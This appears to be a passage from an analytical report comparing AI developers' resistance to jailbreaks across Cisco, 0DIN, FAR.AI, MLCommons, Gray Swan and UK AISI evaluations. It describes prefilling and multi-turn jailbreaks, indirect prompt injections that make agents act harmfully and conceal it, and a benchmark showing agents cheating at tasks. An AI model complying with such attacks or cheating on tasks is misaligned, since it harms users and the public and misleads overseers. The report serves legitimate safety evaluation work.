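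Cisco sells AI security products, and it argues in its summary of the study that if no model is safe in conversation, protection has to move outside the model. That conclusion suits its business, though this doesn't make the measurements wrong. Cisco also links the results to company culture. It reports that models with wide gaps between the single-prompt and conversation tests tended to come from labs that emphasise capability in public, while narrow gaps were more common among labs that emphasise safety. The Claude models fit this pattern, with rates of 2.19% to 3.64% on single prompts and 11.16% to 16.20% in conversation. Cisco reports the same pattern in its earlier study of eight open-weight models. But the two studies cover few companies, and the pattern depends on a loose reading of their public statements. It also depends on a gap that can change greatly with one setting, as when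 Grok's fell from 54 points to 19.

Conley and Chang have a better argument for paying attention to the multi-turn figures. They cite Ren and colleagues, who found that models' scores on static attacks tend to rise with general capability, while scores on adaptive attacks are much less closely related to it. If so, a good multi-turn result is more likely to reflect work on safety than a good static result, which may partly reflect a more capable model.

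### A second test of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast

An academic team had tested three of the same models four months earlier. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also covered Grok 4.1 Fast and two Chinese models, Alibaba's Qwen3-VL and ByteDance's Doubao 1.8. It reports a safe rate, the share of answers that were safe. For text, the team measured this rate once on standard safety benchmarks and once under established jailbreak attacks.

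| Model | Standard benchmarks | Under attack | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 91.59% (1st) | 54.26% (1st) | 37.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.06% (2nd) | 41.17% (3rd) | 46.9 |
| Doubao 1.8 | 82.09% (3rd) | 31.43% (5th) | 50.7 |
| Qwen3-VL | 80.19% (4th) | 33.42% (4th) | 46.8 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 66.60% (5th) | 46.39% (2nd) | 20.2 |

Grok rose from last place to second. Ma and colleagues still write that it "ranks last or near-last across all dimensions", but their own score for Grok under attack contradicts this. Their summary makes xAI's results look more consistent than they were.

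Their results agree surprisingly well with Cisco's. On ordinary tests and single prompts, both teams found GPT-5.2 safest, followed by Gemini 3 Pro and then Grok 4.1 Fast. Under heavier attack, GPT-5.2 was still safest in both, but Grok moved ahead of Gemini, provided that Cisco's comparison uses Grok with reasoning on. Because the teams used different prompts and methods, this reversal probably isn't an artifact of one test. Gemini 3 Pro seems to have been good at refusing plain requests but poor at resisting heavier attacks.

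The order of the other models is less certain. For three of the five benchmarks, Ma and colleagues used an open Qwen model to remove the easy questions before testing. This left questions that a Qwen model found difficult, which may have put Qwen3-VL at a disadvantage. Another Qwen model then graded most of the answers. One of the five benchmarks uses multiple-choice questions to measure social bias, which has little to do with whether an attacker can get dangerous help. Scores on that benchmark ranged from 45% to 99%. Because the benchmarks count equally, that range could move a model's average by almost 11 points, far more than the 3.5 points between GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro or the 1.9 between Doubao and Qwen3-VL.

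The order changed again when Ma and colleagues added images. Under attack, GPT-5.2 came first with 97.24%, higher than its score on the ordinary image benchmarks. Qwen3-VL came second with 78.89%, ahead of Gemini 3 Pro (75.44%) and Grok (68.34%).

### Why GPT-5.6 looks weak in one ranking and strong in another

0DIN collects jailbreaks from security researchers and runs them against publicly available models. In its July 2026 *LLM Security Rankings*, GPT-5.6 failed 617 of 1,697 probes, or 36%, twice the average of 18%. Of the 22 models ranked, only two of Meta's Llama 4 models did worse. In the same month, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol among 1,500 attacks. The two also rank the companies differently. 0DIN lists OpenAI's GPT as a more jailbroken model family than Grok or Google's Flash, whereas FAR.AI found OpenAI's model far stronger than Google's and SpaceXAI's.

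The scan date is unlikely to explain this. 0DIN tested GPT-5.6 with 1,697 probes and the other four models at the bottom of its ranking with 1,385, so it probably scanned GPT-5.6 recently.

A quirk of one model variant is a weak explanation for GPT-5.6's poor result on 0DIN's list, because the earlier releases GPT-5.4 (36%) and GPT-5.2 (34%) have almost the same failure rates. The variant might still matter, since 0DIN doesn't say which version of GPT-5.6 it tested, and Cisco's results differ by a factor of two within the GPT-5.4 family.

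Evaluations define a successful attack very differently. If every attack worked on 36% of requests, none would reach FAR.AI's 75% threshold, and the two results would not conflict. 0DIN doesn't publish a success rule with its ranking, and the choice of rule can greatly change the results. Nguyen and colleagues used one AI-rewriting attack on two small open models and scored it in two ways. Searching for refusal phrases made the models look about equally weak, with success rates of 98% for Vicuna-7B and 100% for Qwen3-8B. Using an AI grader to check the content of the answers gave rates of 64% and 4%, which made Qwen3-8B look many times stronger.

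Even so, the threshold is probably not the whole explanation. FAR.AI checked a sample of answers from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 by hand and found no jailbreaks, which would be surprising if a third of attacks on those topics had succeeded against OpenAI's model.

The two rankings most likely differ mainly because they cover different harm topics. FAR.AI tested only requests about weapons, explosives and cyberattacks. 0DIN gives no breakdown by topic, but a general collection of jailbreaks may well include many requests about less dangerous topics. Developers protect some topics better than others, as the UK's AI Security Institute found within a single model. OpenAI could have excellent defences against weapons requests and mediocre ones elsewhere, in which case both rankings would be accurate for the requests they cover.

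The way 0DIN gathers its probes may also count against OpenAI. An exploit enters the collection after a researcher finds it and 0DIN validates it, which presumably means it worked on some model. Researchers are likely to spend more time on popular models, and attacks developed on GPT models would tend to work best on GPT models. A less popular model could then score well because few people had tried to break it. 0DIN doesn't state where each probe came from, so this is only a possibility.

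The unequal number of probes adds more uncertainty. If the newer set includes all 1,385 older probes, GPT-5.6 was tested on 312 additional ones. Its failure rate on the older probes could then be anywhere from 22%, if every new probe broke through, to 45%, if none did. That range extends well below and well above GPT-5.4's failure rate.

### One model, from almost no failures to almost nothing else

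Kimi K3.1 Pro shows how much a single model's results can vary. Moonshot AI, a Beijing startup, announced the model in October 2026 and planned to release its weights. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reported that the company had deliberately reduced the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks.

FAR.AI tested Kimi K3.1 Pro in November (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026, *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*). When asked directly for help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks, the model complied 0.3% of the time. The researchers then used a prefilling attack, in which the attacker writes the beginning of the model's answer. Using the same short text every time, they got harmful help on up to 99.4% of requests.

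Kimi K3.1 Pro would rank among the safest models on direct requests alone, but close to the bottom of any list under this one attack. Both figures are accurate, but their average would not describe any situation that a user or an attacker would encounter. The low figure on direct requests shows that Moonshot had trained the model to refuse, while the high figure under attack shows that the training was shallow, at least against this kind of attack.

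The way a developer releases its model affects how much a prefilling attack matters. A company that hosts a closed model can stop users from writing the start of the model's answer, but anyone running open weights controls the whole exchange. The developer also can't patch copies of the weights that people have already downloaded, as FAR.AI notes about DeepSeek in *Security Stress Test*. Some of the gap between Moonshot and its American competitors therefore comes from the decision to publish weights, which is a choice about safety but doesn't show how much Moonshot spends on it.

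Moonshot's cut to Kimi's hacking ability would not show up in a compliance rate. If the cut worked, a jailbroken Kimi would still agree to help with a cyberattack but would help less well. That is still a successful jailbreak by the usual definition, even though Moonshot gave up some of the model's usefulness to make it less dangerous.

### Subtracting what the model does without an attack

A success rate under attack mixes two things, the weakness that the attack exploits and the harmful answers that the model would have given anyway. MLCommons, an industry group that develops benchmarks, separates them by subtraction. Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate Security*, define the Resilience Gap as

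Resilience Gap = safe rate without jailbreaks − safe rate with jailbreaks

Comparisons of a model's results with and without an attack use the same grader for both, which removes some of the errors discussed earlier. If a test includes requests that a developer is willing to let its model answer, those answers count against the model in both results and mostly cancel out. Errors from a grader that wrongly flags certain harmless answers also mostly cancel out, as long as it makes the mistake equally often with and without the attack.

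For Kimi K3.1 Pro, the safe rate falls from 99.7% to as low as 0.6%, a gap of 99.1 points. The gap is a good measure here because it shows how completely the attack undid the model's training.

Ranking models by how much safety they lose under attack works badly when a model is already unsafe. In the tests by Ma and colleagues, Grok 4.1 Fast lost 20.2 points under attack and GPT-5.2 lost 37.3, so a ranking by points lost puts Grok first, though its safe rate was the lowest before the attacks. Comparing proportions doesn't help, because Grok kept 70% of its original safe rate and GPT-5.2 kept 59%. (These are not strict Resilience Gaps, which require the same underlying requests with and without attacks.) But GPT-5.2 was safer than Grok both with and without attacks, so there seems to be little reason to prefer Grok for its smaller gap. A developer could even shrink its gap by making its model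 less safe to begin with.

Goel and colleagues avoid part of this difficulty by reporting the safety grade and the grade under attack alongside the gap. According to MLCommons, none of 39 models did as well under attack as in the ordinary safety test. But no one can use these results to compare companies yet, because the October 2025 version is a draft and MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* lists the results without vendors' names.

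### Counting the attacker's effort

A test that allows many tries can hide how much harder one model is to break than another. To avoid this, Ehghaghi and colleagues propose measuring how much computation an attacker needs to break each model, just as cryptographers rate a cipher by the work required to break it.

They count basic arithmetic operations. Running a model takes roughly 2 × N × L operations, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) and L is the number of tokens, or pieces of text. They also count the operations used by the grader and by any AI model that helps the attacker. Their main score is the average number of operations used per request by the time half of the requests have succeeded.

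Suppose each try takes 2 trillion operations and the attacker has 100 requests. The first round succeeds on 30 of them. The attacker tries the remaining 70 again and 15 succeed, then tries the remaining 55 and 10 succeed. The attacker has now succeeded on 55 requests, more than half, after 100 + 70 + 55 = 225 tries. The average is 2.25 tries per request, so the score is 4.5 trillion operations. A higher score means the model is harder to jailbreak. If an attack doesn't succeed on half of the requests within ten tries, the score is infinite.

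The open model Tulu 3, which is available at several stages of training, became easier to break in the last two. After the model had learned from example answers, the attack that uses an AI model to rewrite requests never reached 50% success. After the model was trained on human preferences, the attack reached 50% at 79.9 trillion operations per request, and after a final stage of reinforcement learning, at 72.4 trillion. Someone who measured safety investment by the total amount of work done after the basic model was finished would expect these stages to make Tulu 3 harder to break.

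The cost of breaking a single model varied up to about fivefold between categories of harm, so a model with a good overall score can still be cheap to attack in one category.

Counting operations avoids the distortion that API prices cause in FAR.AI's dollar figures, but it favors larger models because the count includes running the target. A larger model therefore looks more robust even if jailbreaking it takes the same number of tries. Templates took 2.8 times as much computation on the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 as on the half-billion-parameter version, but the success rate after ten tries fell only from 99% to 94%.

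Ehghaghi and colleagues tested only open models of up to 8 billion parameters. Outsiders could not easily repeat the calculation for Claude or GPT, because the companies keep their models' sizes secret. The review *SoK* (2026) suggests measuring time and tokens instead, including the tokens used by the attacker's own AI models. Testers can record both for a closed model. No unit of effort is neutral, however, because time depends on the attacker's skill and tokens depend on how much the target writes.

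### Weighting jailbreaks by severity

Success rates normally treat every successful jailbreak as equally bad. The Frontier Model Forum has proposed a scale that would instead grade each jailbreak by capability gained, scope and ease of use. Ferreira compares it to CVSS, which security teams use to score software flaws from 0 to 10.

Weighting successful attacks by severity can easily reverse a ranking. In a hypothetical test, 40 of 100 attacks on model A produce insults, while 6 of 100 on model B produce real help with a weapon. Unweighted, A looks almost seven times worse. If a weapons answer counts ten times as much as an insult, B scores 60 and A scores 40, so B looks worse. With a weight of five, B scores 30 and A is worse again. Someone has to choose the weight, which would be hard to derive from the tests.

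The scale would help with some of the conflicts above. In a test like Cisco's, it would stop profanity from counting as much as help with a cyberattack. If 0DIN published severity grades for its probes, readers could see whether GPT-5.6 fails mainly on minor ones. The attack on Kimi K3.1 Pro would presumably score high for scope and ease, since one short text worked in every domain tested. Its score for capability gained is harder to guess, particularly for hacking, because Moonshot says it weakened the model in that area.

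A jailbreak of a very capable model gives an attacker more than the same jailbreak of a weak one, so severity scores that include capability will tend to favour companies with weaker models, whatever they spend on safeguards. Such scores make sense for deciding which jailbreak to fix first, which is how software security teams use CVSS, but less sense for judging how much effort a developer has put into safety.

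A scale for grading individual jailbreaks also doesn't provide a way to combine the grades into a score for each company. Adding them up would penalize companies whose models attract the most attackers, and using only the worst grade would make one bad discovery count for more than a hundred moderate ones. Because the Forum is an industry body, outsiders would also have good reason to want some say in the grades.

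### What a ranking has to survive

For a comparison of two companies to count as evidence about them, their order should at least stay the same when a tester changes the kind of attack, the grader and the harm topic. The gap between them should also be larger than the differences among each company's own models and settings. If turning on reasoning changes a model's score by 45 points, a 30-point difference between that model and a competitor's is not yet evidence about either developer.

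Google and xAI cannot be ranked against each other by this standard. Gemini did better than Grok in FAR.AI's test and on Cisco's single prompts, but Grok did better under attack in the January study. In Cisco's multi-turn test, the order depends on whether Grok is run with or without reasoning.

The results also don't clearly rank Anthropic and OpenAI. In Cisco's multi-turn test, attack success rates for the Claude models ranged from 11.16% to 16.20%, and GPT-5.4 Mini and Nano fell within that range. The larger GPT models did worse, but FAR.AI's later test found no universal jailbreak for either company's flagship model.

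OpenAI's lead over Google is much more consistent across tests. GPT-5.2 beat Gemini 3 Pro in both of Cisco's tests and in both of the main text tests by Ma and colleagues. Newer models from the two companies ranked in the same order in FAR.AI's test and in Gray Swan's test of safeguards against chemical misuse. In Cisco's multi-turn test, the 49-point gap between GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro was also about four times the spread among OpenAI's own models. 0DIN's ranking is the exception, but it is the weakest of these sources because it lacks detail about which topics it covered and what counted as a successful attack. OpenAI's safeguards were therefore probably stronger than Google's over this period, at least for the kinds of harm that most of these tests cover. A ranking should also hold against human attackers who adapt as they go, but few of these tests included them.

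## Public red-teaming competitions

Public competitions use human attackers, which most of these tests lack. The security firm Gray Swan has long run a series of them on the Arena, an online platform where it pays participants for breaking AI models. By early December 2026, it had held 19 challenges covering 147 models and paid more than $1 million in prizes.

The first challenge, in September 2024, seemed to show that investment in safeguards made models harder to jailbreak. Kahn (2026) interviewed Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, for *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* and reported that participants often broke Chinese open models within minutes. They took many hours to break models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which had put much more money and attention into safeguards. Skilled participants could still usually break those models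 within about a day.

### How a competition produces a success rate

Participants choose a model and a scenario on a website, try an attack and see the reply at once. The models have invented names, so participants can't simply choose which company to attack. In one competition, Gray Swan gave each participant a different set of names and listed the models alphabetically, which made the default model effectively random. But participants can still notice that one model is easy to jailbreak and spend their time on it.

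Participants in the spring 2025 challenge could win prizes for the most breaks, for speed, for the first break of a particular model in a particular scenario, and for a newcomer's first success. They could also win money by reporting over-refusals, in which a model turns down a harmless request. An automated system judged each break. Staff at the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) handled appeals, and its American counterpart was a co-judge.

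Gray Swan calculates the attack success rate against a model by dividing the number of breaks by the number of chats or attempts. In its current Arena figures, each user message is an attempt, so a break at the end of a ten-message conversation counts as one success in ten attempts. This makes the rates look low compared with tests that count whole conversations or requests.

### The spring 2025 agent challenge

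*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin et al., 2025) describes a competition in which almost 2,000 people attacked 22 models in 44 scenarios from 8 March to 6 April 2025. In each scenario, an AI agent had rules to follow and simulated tools, and the attacker tried to make it break a particular rule, for example by disclosing another patient's medical records. Participants made about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000 (about 3.4%) succeeded.

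Gray Swan (2025) published the rates by model but withheld the names of seven models at their developers' request. The other 15 had these rates:

| Developer | Named models | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 4 | 1.47% | 2.44% |
| OpenAI | 6 | 2.41% | 4.75% |
| Cohere | 1 | 3.72% | 3.72% |
| xAI | 1 | 4.15% | 4.15% |
| Meta | 2 | 5.89% | 6.49% |
| Mistral | 1 | 6.23% | 6.23% |

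The most robust model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning on, and the least robust was Llama 3.3 70B. Anthropic's models were similarly robust, but OpenAI's varied so widely that two of them, both versions of the small reasoning model o3-mini, did worse than xAI's Grok 2. A comparison that tested only o3-mini would therefore have ranked OpenAI behind xAI, even though GPT-4o placed just behind most of Anthropic's models.

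Google and Amazon also had models in the challenge. None of the named models is theirs, so their entries must be among the seven hidden ones, which had rates between 2.99% and 4.64%. When developers can choose whether to be named, they may keep the results they like least out of the public table.

Zou and colleagues then collected 4,700 of the best attacks and tried them on 19 models, including two that had not taken part. With a single query per scenario, the models broke the rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios, depending on the model. With ten queries, most models broke them in close to 100% of scenarios, and nearly all reached 100% within 100 queries.

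These results are compatible with a competition rate of 1.47%. The competition rate includes every failed idea, typing error and beginner's first try, so it is better evidence of how much effort an attack takes to discover. The collection contains only attacks that had already worked on some model, which makes it better evidence of what happens once attackers share their discoveries. At 100 queries the developers' models show almost no difference, although their competition rates differed by a factor of more than four.

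### The indirect prompt injection competition

Gray Swan's next major study, published in March 2026, covered only indirect prompt injection, the kind hidden in material the agent reads. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reported roughly 272,000 attempts by 464 people against 13 models. The researchers designed 41 scenarios and used 37 for the final results. The agents used software tools, wrote code or operated a computer through its screen.

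To succeed, an attack had to make the agent take a harmful action, such as marking an urgent email as read, and usually also had to keep the agent's final reply from revealing that anything was wrong. In most scenarios, a program checked the action and an AI judge scored the reply.

Participants could try an attack as often as they liked before submitting it for judging. They made 67,634 submissions, of which 8,648 succeeded, a success rate of 12.8% per submission but only 3.2% per attempt. Dziemian and colleagues base their headline rates on attempts, so a successful attempt that nobody submitted counts as a failure.

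Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest attack success rate, at 0.5%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest, at 8.5%. Attackers succeeded against Opus in 13 of the 37 scenarios and against Gemini in all of them. The other two Claude models had rates of 1.0% and 1.3%, so the Claude models differed much less from each other than from Gemini. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more for robustness than its general capability.

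The settings don't explain Gemini's poor result. The organisers turned off reasoning for most models but left it on for Gemini, which probably helped it if anything. The mix of scenarios did contribute, because attacks succeeded against Gemini 16.2% of the time when it operated a computer and 8.9% when it used tools. Without the computer scenarios, it would still have come last, but by much less.

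Gray Swan also asked developers to turn off the filters that some of them normally run in front of their models. This makes the models easier to compare directly, but it hides part of what developers spent on safety. A company that relied mainly on such filters would have looked less robust in the competition than its product is in normal use.

Meta's SecAlign-70B did worse than the Claude and GPT families, even though researchers had trained it specifically to resist prompt injection.

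### The Frontier Hazard Tracker and the November 2026 Hazard Hunt

Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker on 1 December 2026, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). The tracker covers 17 benchmarks and has reports on 78 models. The benchmarks include jailbreak tests for chemical and biological weapons, each with results for 54 models.

The four newest reports in early December were all on models from Google and OpenAI. Three of them give these chances that one attempt succeeds:

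| Model | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

OpenAI's two models differ by 0.9 percentage points on chemical weapons and 0.4 on biological weapons. Gemini 4 Neon trails the weaker of them by 3.4 and 2.9 points respectively, so the gap between the companies is several times larger than the gap between OpenAI's two models.

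A single model can still be a poor guide to its developer. On the tracker's test of how often agents cheat at ordinary tasks, Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%, and Faisal reports a rate of 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. That test involves no attacker, so it doesn't measure jailbreak robustness, but it shows how much one company's models can vary.

The latest Arena competition, the Hazard Hunt, ran from 16 to 27 November 2026. The table compares it with the two earlier ones.

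| Competition | Models | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent challenge, spring 2025 | 22 | 1.47% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning on) | 6.49% (Llama 3.3 70B) |
| Indirect prompt injection, published March 2026 | 13 | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.5) | 8.5% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| Hazard Hunt, November 2026 | 24 | 0.3% (GPT-6.1 Terra) | 11.4% (Nemotron 3.5 Super VL) |

The highest rate was about 4 times the lowest in the first competition, 17 times in the second and 38 times in the third. These ratios are hard to compare because the tasks and the models entered changed between competitions, and the way of counting attempts may have changed too. The last ratio is also sensitive to rounding, since a lowest rate reported as 0.3% could give a ratio anywhere from about 33 to 46. The gap between the best-defended models and the rest may still have grown, and Fredrikson says that developers have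 made their models substantially more robust since 2024.

### When attackers choose their targets

Participants in a competition decide what to attack and when to stop, which can distort the success rate per attempt. A laboratory test instead subjects each model to the same number of attacks of each kind.

Which of two models looks safer can depend on whether attackers stop after their first success. Suppose an attack on hypothetical model D succeeds half the time in one scenario and one time in 100 in another, while an attack on model E succeeds one time in 20 in both. If attackers stop as soon as they have broken a model in a scenario, they need on average 2 + 100 = 102 attempts to break D in both, and 20 + 20 = 40 to break E. The measured rates are then 2 in 102 (2.0%) for D and 2 in 40 (5.0%) for E, so D looks safer. If attackers instead made equal numbers of attempts in each scenario,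 the rates would be 25.5% for D and 5.0% for E, so E would look safer.

Gray Swan ranked participants in the spring 2025 challenge by unique breaks and then by speed, so they presumably had no ranking incentive to repeat a break. The top five all finished with exactly 924 breaks, which is 21 models times 44 scenarios. They had probably broken every model in every scenario, so for them the models differed only in how long they took to break.

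The chat counts fit this explanation. The three most robust models each received between 98,000 and 119,000 chats, while the three least robust received between 57,000 and 76,000. Attackers seem to have moved on quickly from models they had jailbroken.

The number of attempts affects the rankings most in the middle of the table. A hidden model called Arcturus placed tenth with an attack success rate of 3.39%, and o3-mini at its high reasoning setting placed nineteenth with 4.75%. Participants broke Arcturus more often, 3,468 times against 3,029, but it ranked higher because they also attacked it many more times. The rankings at the top and bottom are more reliable because the success rates and the numbers of breaks point the same way. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning on had the lowest rate and fewer breaks than any model except o3, which joined late. Llama 3.3 70B had the highest rate and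 the most breaks.

In the prompt injection competition, attackers made more attempts against the weakest model (19,600 on Gemini 2.5 Pro) than against the strongest (12,000 on Claude Opus 4.5). Extra attempts raise the attack success rate if people concentrate them on scenarios they already know are easy, but not by themselves. Dziemian and colleagues argue that the ranking still reflects the models' robustness. Most models had between 130 and 160 attackers, the rates showed no clear relation to the number of attackers, and the order stayed largely stable throughout the competition. They also warn against treating the absolute rates as measures of security in real use. Both points seem right. The competition is good evidence that Opus was harder to break than Gemini, but much weaker evidence that it was 17 times as hard.

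### Attacks that transfer between models

Participants also reuse attacks, so the first attempt on a model may use an attack that has already worked on another. Zou and colleagues suspect that this inflated the 2.50% rate of OpenAI's o3, which joined the 2025 challenge late and had only about 14,000 chats.

A few people can have a large effect on the results. In the prompt injection competition, one participant's template, with small changes, worked against 9 models and in 21 of the 41 scenarios. Without that participant, several models might have looked noticeably safer.

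Dziemian and colleagues tested transfer by rerunning 2,679 successful attacks against all 13 models and two others. The attacks worked 2.5% of the time on Claude Opus 4.5, compared with 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, 51% on Amazon's Nova 1 Premier and 53% on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL. Gemini no longer ranked last when every model faced nearly the same attacks, so some of its poor result in the competition probably came from which attacks participants chose to try on it.

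The most useful finding for comparing developers is that attacks on robust models tend to work on weaker ones, but not the reverse. The 44 attacks in the collection that had broken Opus worked on every other model between 44% and 81% of the time, while none of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL worked on Opus. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which helped design the analysis, emphasises the same asymmetry in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*.

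The asymmetry in how attacks transfer suggests that some models are generally more robust to this kind of attack. If each model only had its own particular weaknesses, attacks would transfer about equally badly in both directions. The asymmetry also makes it less likely that Opus came first because participants happened to choose attacks it resists well. But part of the effect may come from differences in skill, since the participants who broke Opus were probably better attackers than most.

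The collection is biased in favour of robust models. It contains at most nine attacks per model and scenario, with fewer from robust models than from weak ones, so most of the attacks came from models that were easy to break. The 2.5% for Opus would be higher if the collection had the same number of attacks from each model.

### The age of the models entered

Google first released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 that November. Comparing the models at the two ends of the prompt injection ranking therefore partly means comparing an older model with a newer one.

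The rerun gives some idea of how much this matters, because the two models it added included Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released in the same month as Opus 4.5. The attacks worked on it 16% of the time, so comparing models of the same age removes about two thirds of the 42.5-point gap between Google and Anthropic. Even this comparison may understate Anthropic's lead, because nobody had developed any of the attacks against Gemini 3 Pro. Anthropic was still clearly ahead, but anyone relying on the competition's headline figures would have greatly overestimated its lead over Google's current product.

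Old results can also become misleading as attacks stop working. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) found that the highest published success rates against agents that operate computers are mostly for older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When the researchers rebuilt four well-known attack techniques by hand, all 40 attempts against newer models failed. Forty failures are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 7%, and the handmade versions may be weaker than the originals. But the result is a good reason not to use a 2025 success rate as evidence about a company in late 2026.

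Newer models are sometimes less robust than older ones. In the spring 2025 challenge, Cohere's Command R from August 2024 had a lower attack success rate than OpenAI's o3-mini from January 2025. Zou and colleagues found only limited progress in robustness when they compared all the models by release date.

### Agent security and dangerous knowledge

A prompt injection usually harms the agent's own user, while a jailbreak that gets a model to help with a weapon endangers other people. Developers therefore have different reasons to prevent each. Customers will pay for an agent that doesn't leak their files, so a company could invest heavily in stopping prompt injection without caring much about public safety.

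The results for xAI suggest that a developer's models can resist prompt injection well and still be easy to jailbreak for dangerous help. In the rerun of prompt injections, Grok 4 was among the most robust models, behind the Claude family and close to the GPT models. Yet FAR.AI found that its successor, Grok 4.5, was the easiest of four flagship models to jailbreak for help with weapons and cyberattacks. The comparison isn't exact, because these are different versions and FAR.AI tested months later. Still, prompt injection results alone would give a much better impression of xAI than results on dangerous requests alone.

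The 2025 challenge mixed direct chat attacks with indirect injections. Zou and colleagues report average success rates of 5.7% for direct attacks and 27.1% for indirect ones. (Both exceed the 3.4% success rate across all attempts, so these averages must use a different denominator or weighting.) A model's overall rate thus depends heavily on the mix of direct and indirect attacks. Many of the direct attacks tried to make an agent break the rules of the business using it, and the forbidden content included scams and copyrighted text, so even the direct attacks mostly did not test for dangerous knowledge.

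The tracker's chemical and biological benchmarks are much more relevant to whether a developer protects the public than success rates from the agent competitions, which are better evidence of how well it protects its customers.

### Sponsors, customers and the attack data

Developers help pay for the competitions that rank them. UK AISI was the main sponsor of the 2025 challenge, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other developers contributed to its $171,800 in prizes. UK AISI and several developers also sponsored the prompt injection competition, which had a $40,000 prize pool. In October 2026, Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and the startup Reflection AI funded another prompt injection contest with $300,000 in prizes.

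Some developers also had input into the research. Anthropic, whose model came first in the prompt injection competition, had proposed the competition and made suggestions about its design and the paper. The paper has co-authors from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta.

Gray Swan also sells services to the companies it ranks. Kahn reports that it helps Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind test models before release, and that it runs private arenas for developers in which vetted participants sign nondisclosure agreements. Beam's developer commissioned a similar test, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Gray Swan ran it using Shade, an AI attacker that it trains partly on techniques from the Arena. Gray Swan also has its own products to promote. On 2 December it updated the tracker with prompt injection results for a version of Nemotron 3.5 Super VL listed under the name of its Cygnet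 line.

Zico Kolter, who co-founded Gray Swan and co-wrote both competition papers, joined OpenAI's board in August 2024 and became chair of its safety and security committee. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra came first in the November 2026 Hazard Hunt.

Gray Swan has an independence policy for the tracker and promises to publish every result there. This is stricter than its practice in 2025, when developers could keep their models' names out of the table. But Gray Swan still has a conflict of interest, since it would lose business if a large customer took offence at its ranking.

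The results show little sign of favouritism. Amazon helped with the prompt injection scenarios, yet its Nova 1 Premier was one of the easiest models to break in the rerun. Grok 4 did well although xAI had no stated role in the project. FAR.AI used different attacks and also found Anthropic's and OpenAI's models the hardest to break, although it too has worked with OpenAI.

Access to the attacks may matter more than who pays for the prizes. After the 2025 challenge, Gray Swan gave the co-sponsoring developers the full set of attacks to test their next models. After the prompt injection competition, partner developers received the attacks on their own models and on open models, while CAISI and UK AISI received all the attacks. Gray Swan also draws on Arena attacks for the tracker's tests. It keeps the test items private, but a developer that had trained its models against earlier Arena attacks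 would probably still have an advantage. Some of that advantage would reflect real safety investment and some only familiarity with one tester's attacks, as with the companies that had already worked with FAR.AI.

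## Tests by government bodies

Unlike Cisco and Gray Swan, government testers don't sell security products. The UK's AI Security Institute has about 100 staff and £360 million in public funding, and leading developers let it test some models before release. But it rarely names the models it jailbreaks, so outsiders usually can't tell which company's model each result is for.

*Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (New York Times, 2026) describes four members of the institute's red team, led by Davies, asking a chatbot how to make a biological weapon. When the chatbot refused, they used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts, and it eventually answered. The newspaper agreed not to name the chatbot. The institute recruits from British intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, and many of its staff gave up far higher pay at AI companies.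 Its American counterpart, CAISI, was due to receive only about $10 million in 2026.

### Universal jailbreaks in every system tested

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, summarizes the institute's first two years of testing. The institute found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it tested. With these jailbreaks, models gave forbidden information almost as accurately as a similarly capable model with no safeguards. This finding is stronger than FAR.AI's, because FAR.AI's grader did not check whether answers were correct.

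If the institute recorded only whether it could break a model, every company would get the same result. It therefore measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. UK AISI and Davies have given these times:

| Comparison | Shorter time | Longer time |
|---|---|---|
| Two leading systems released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | over 7 hours |
| Recent models from different companies, biological misuse | about 30 minutes | about 5 hours |
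| One model, biological misuse and other harms | about 10 minutes (other harms) | about 5 hours (biological) |

The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* presents the rise from 10 minutes to over 7 hours, roughly 40-fold, as an improvement "between model generations". UK AISI does not name the two systems or say that one company made both, so the figure may overstate how much any one company improved. Recent models from different companies can differ tenfold, and part of the rise may come from comparing a weaker company's model with a stronger company's.

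The two times also cover different work. The team spent the 10 minutes finding and applying a public attack, and the 7 hours developing a new one. Without the public attack, it might have needed much longer than 10 minutes on the older system. The short time still counts against that system's developer, because anyone could look up an attack that worked on its model.

Luck matters too. Suppose an expert has the same small chance of finding a jailbreak in every minute of work. For two equally well-defended models, the chance that one takes at least r times as long as the other is then

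2 / (1 + r)

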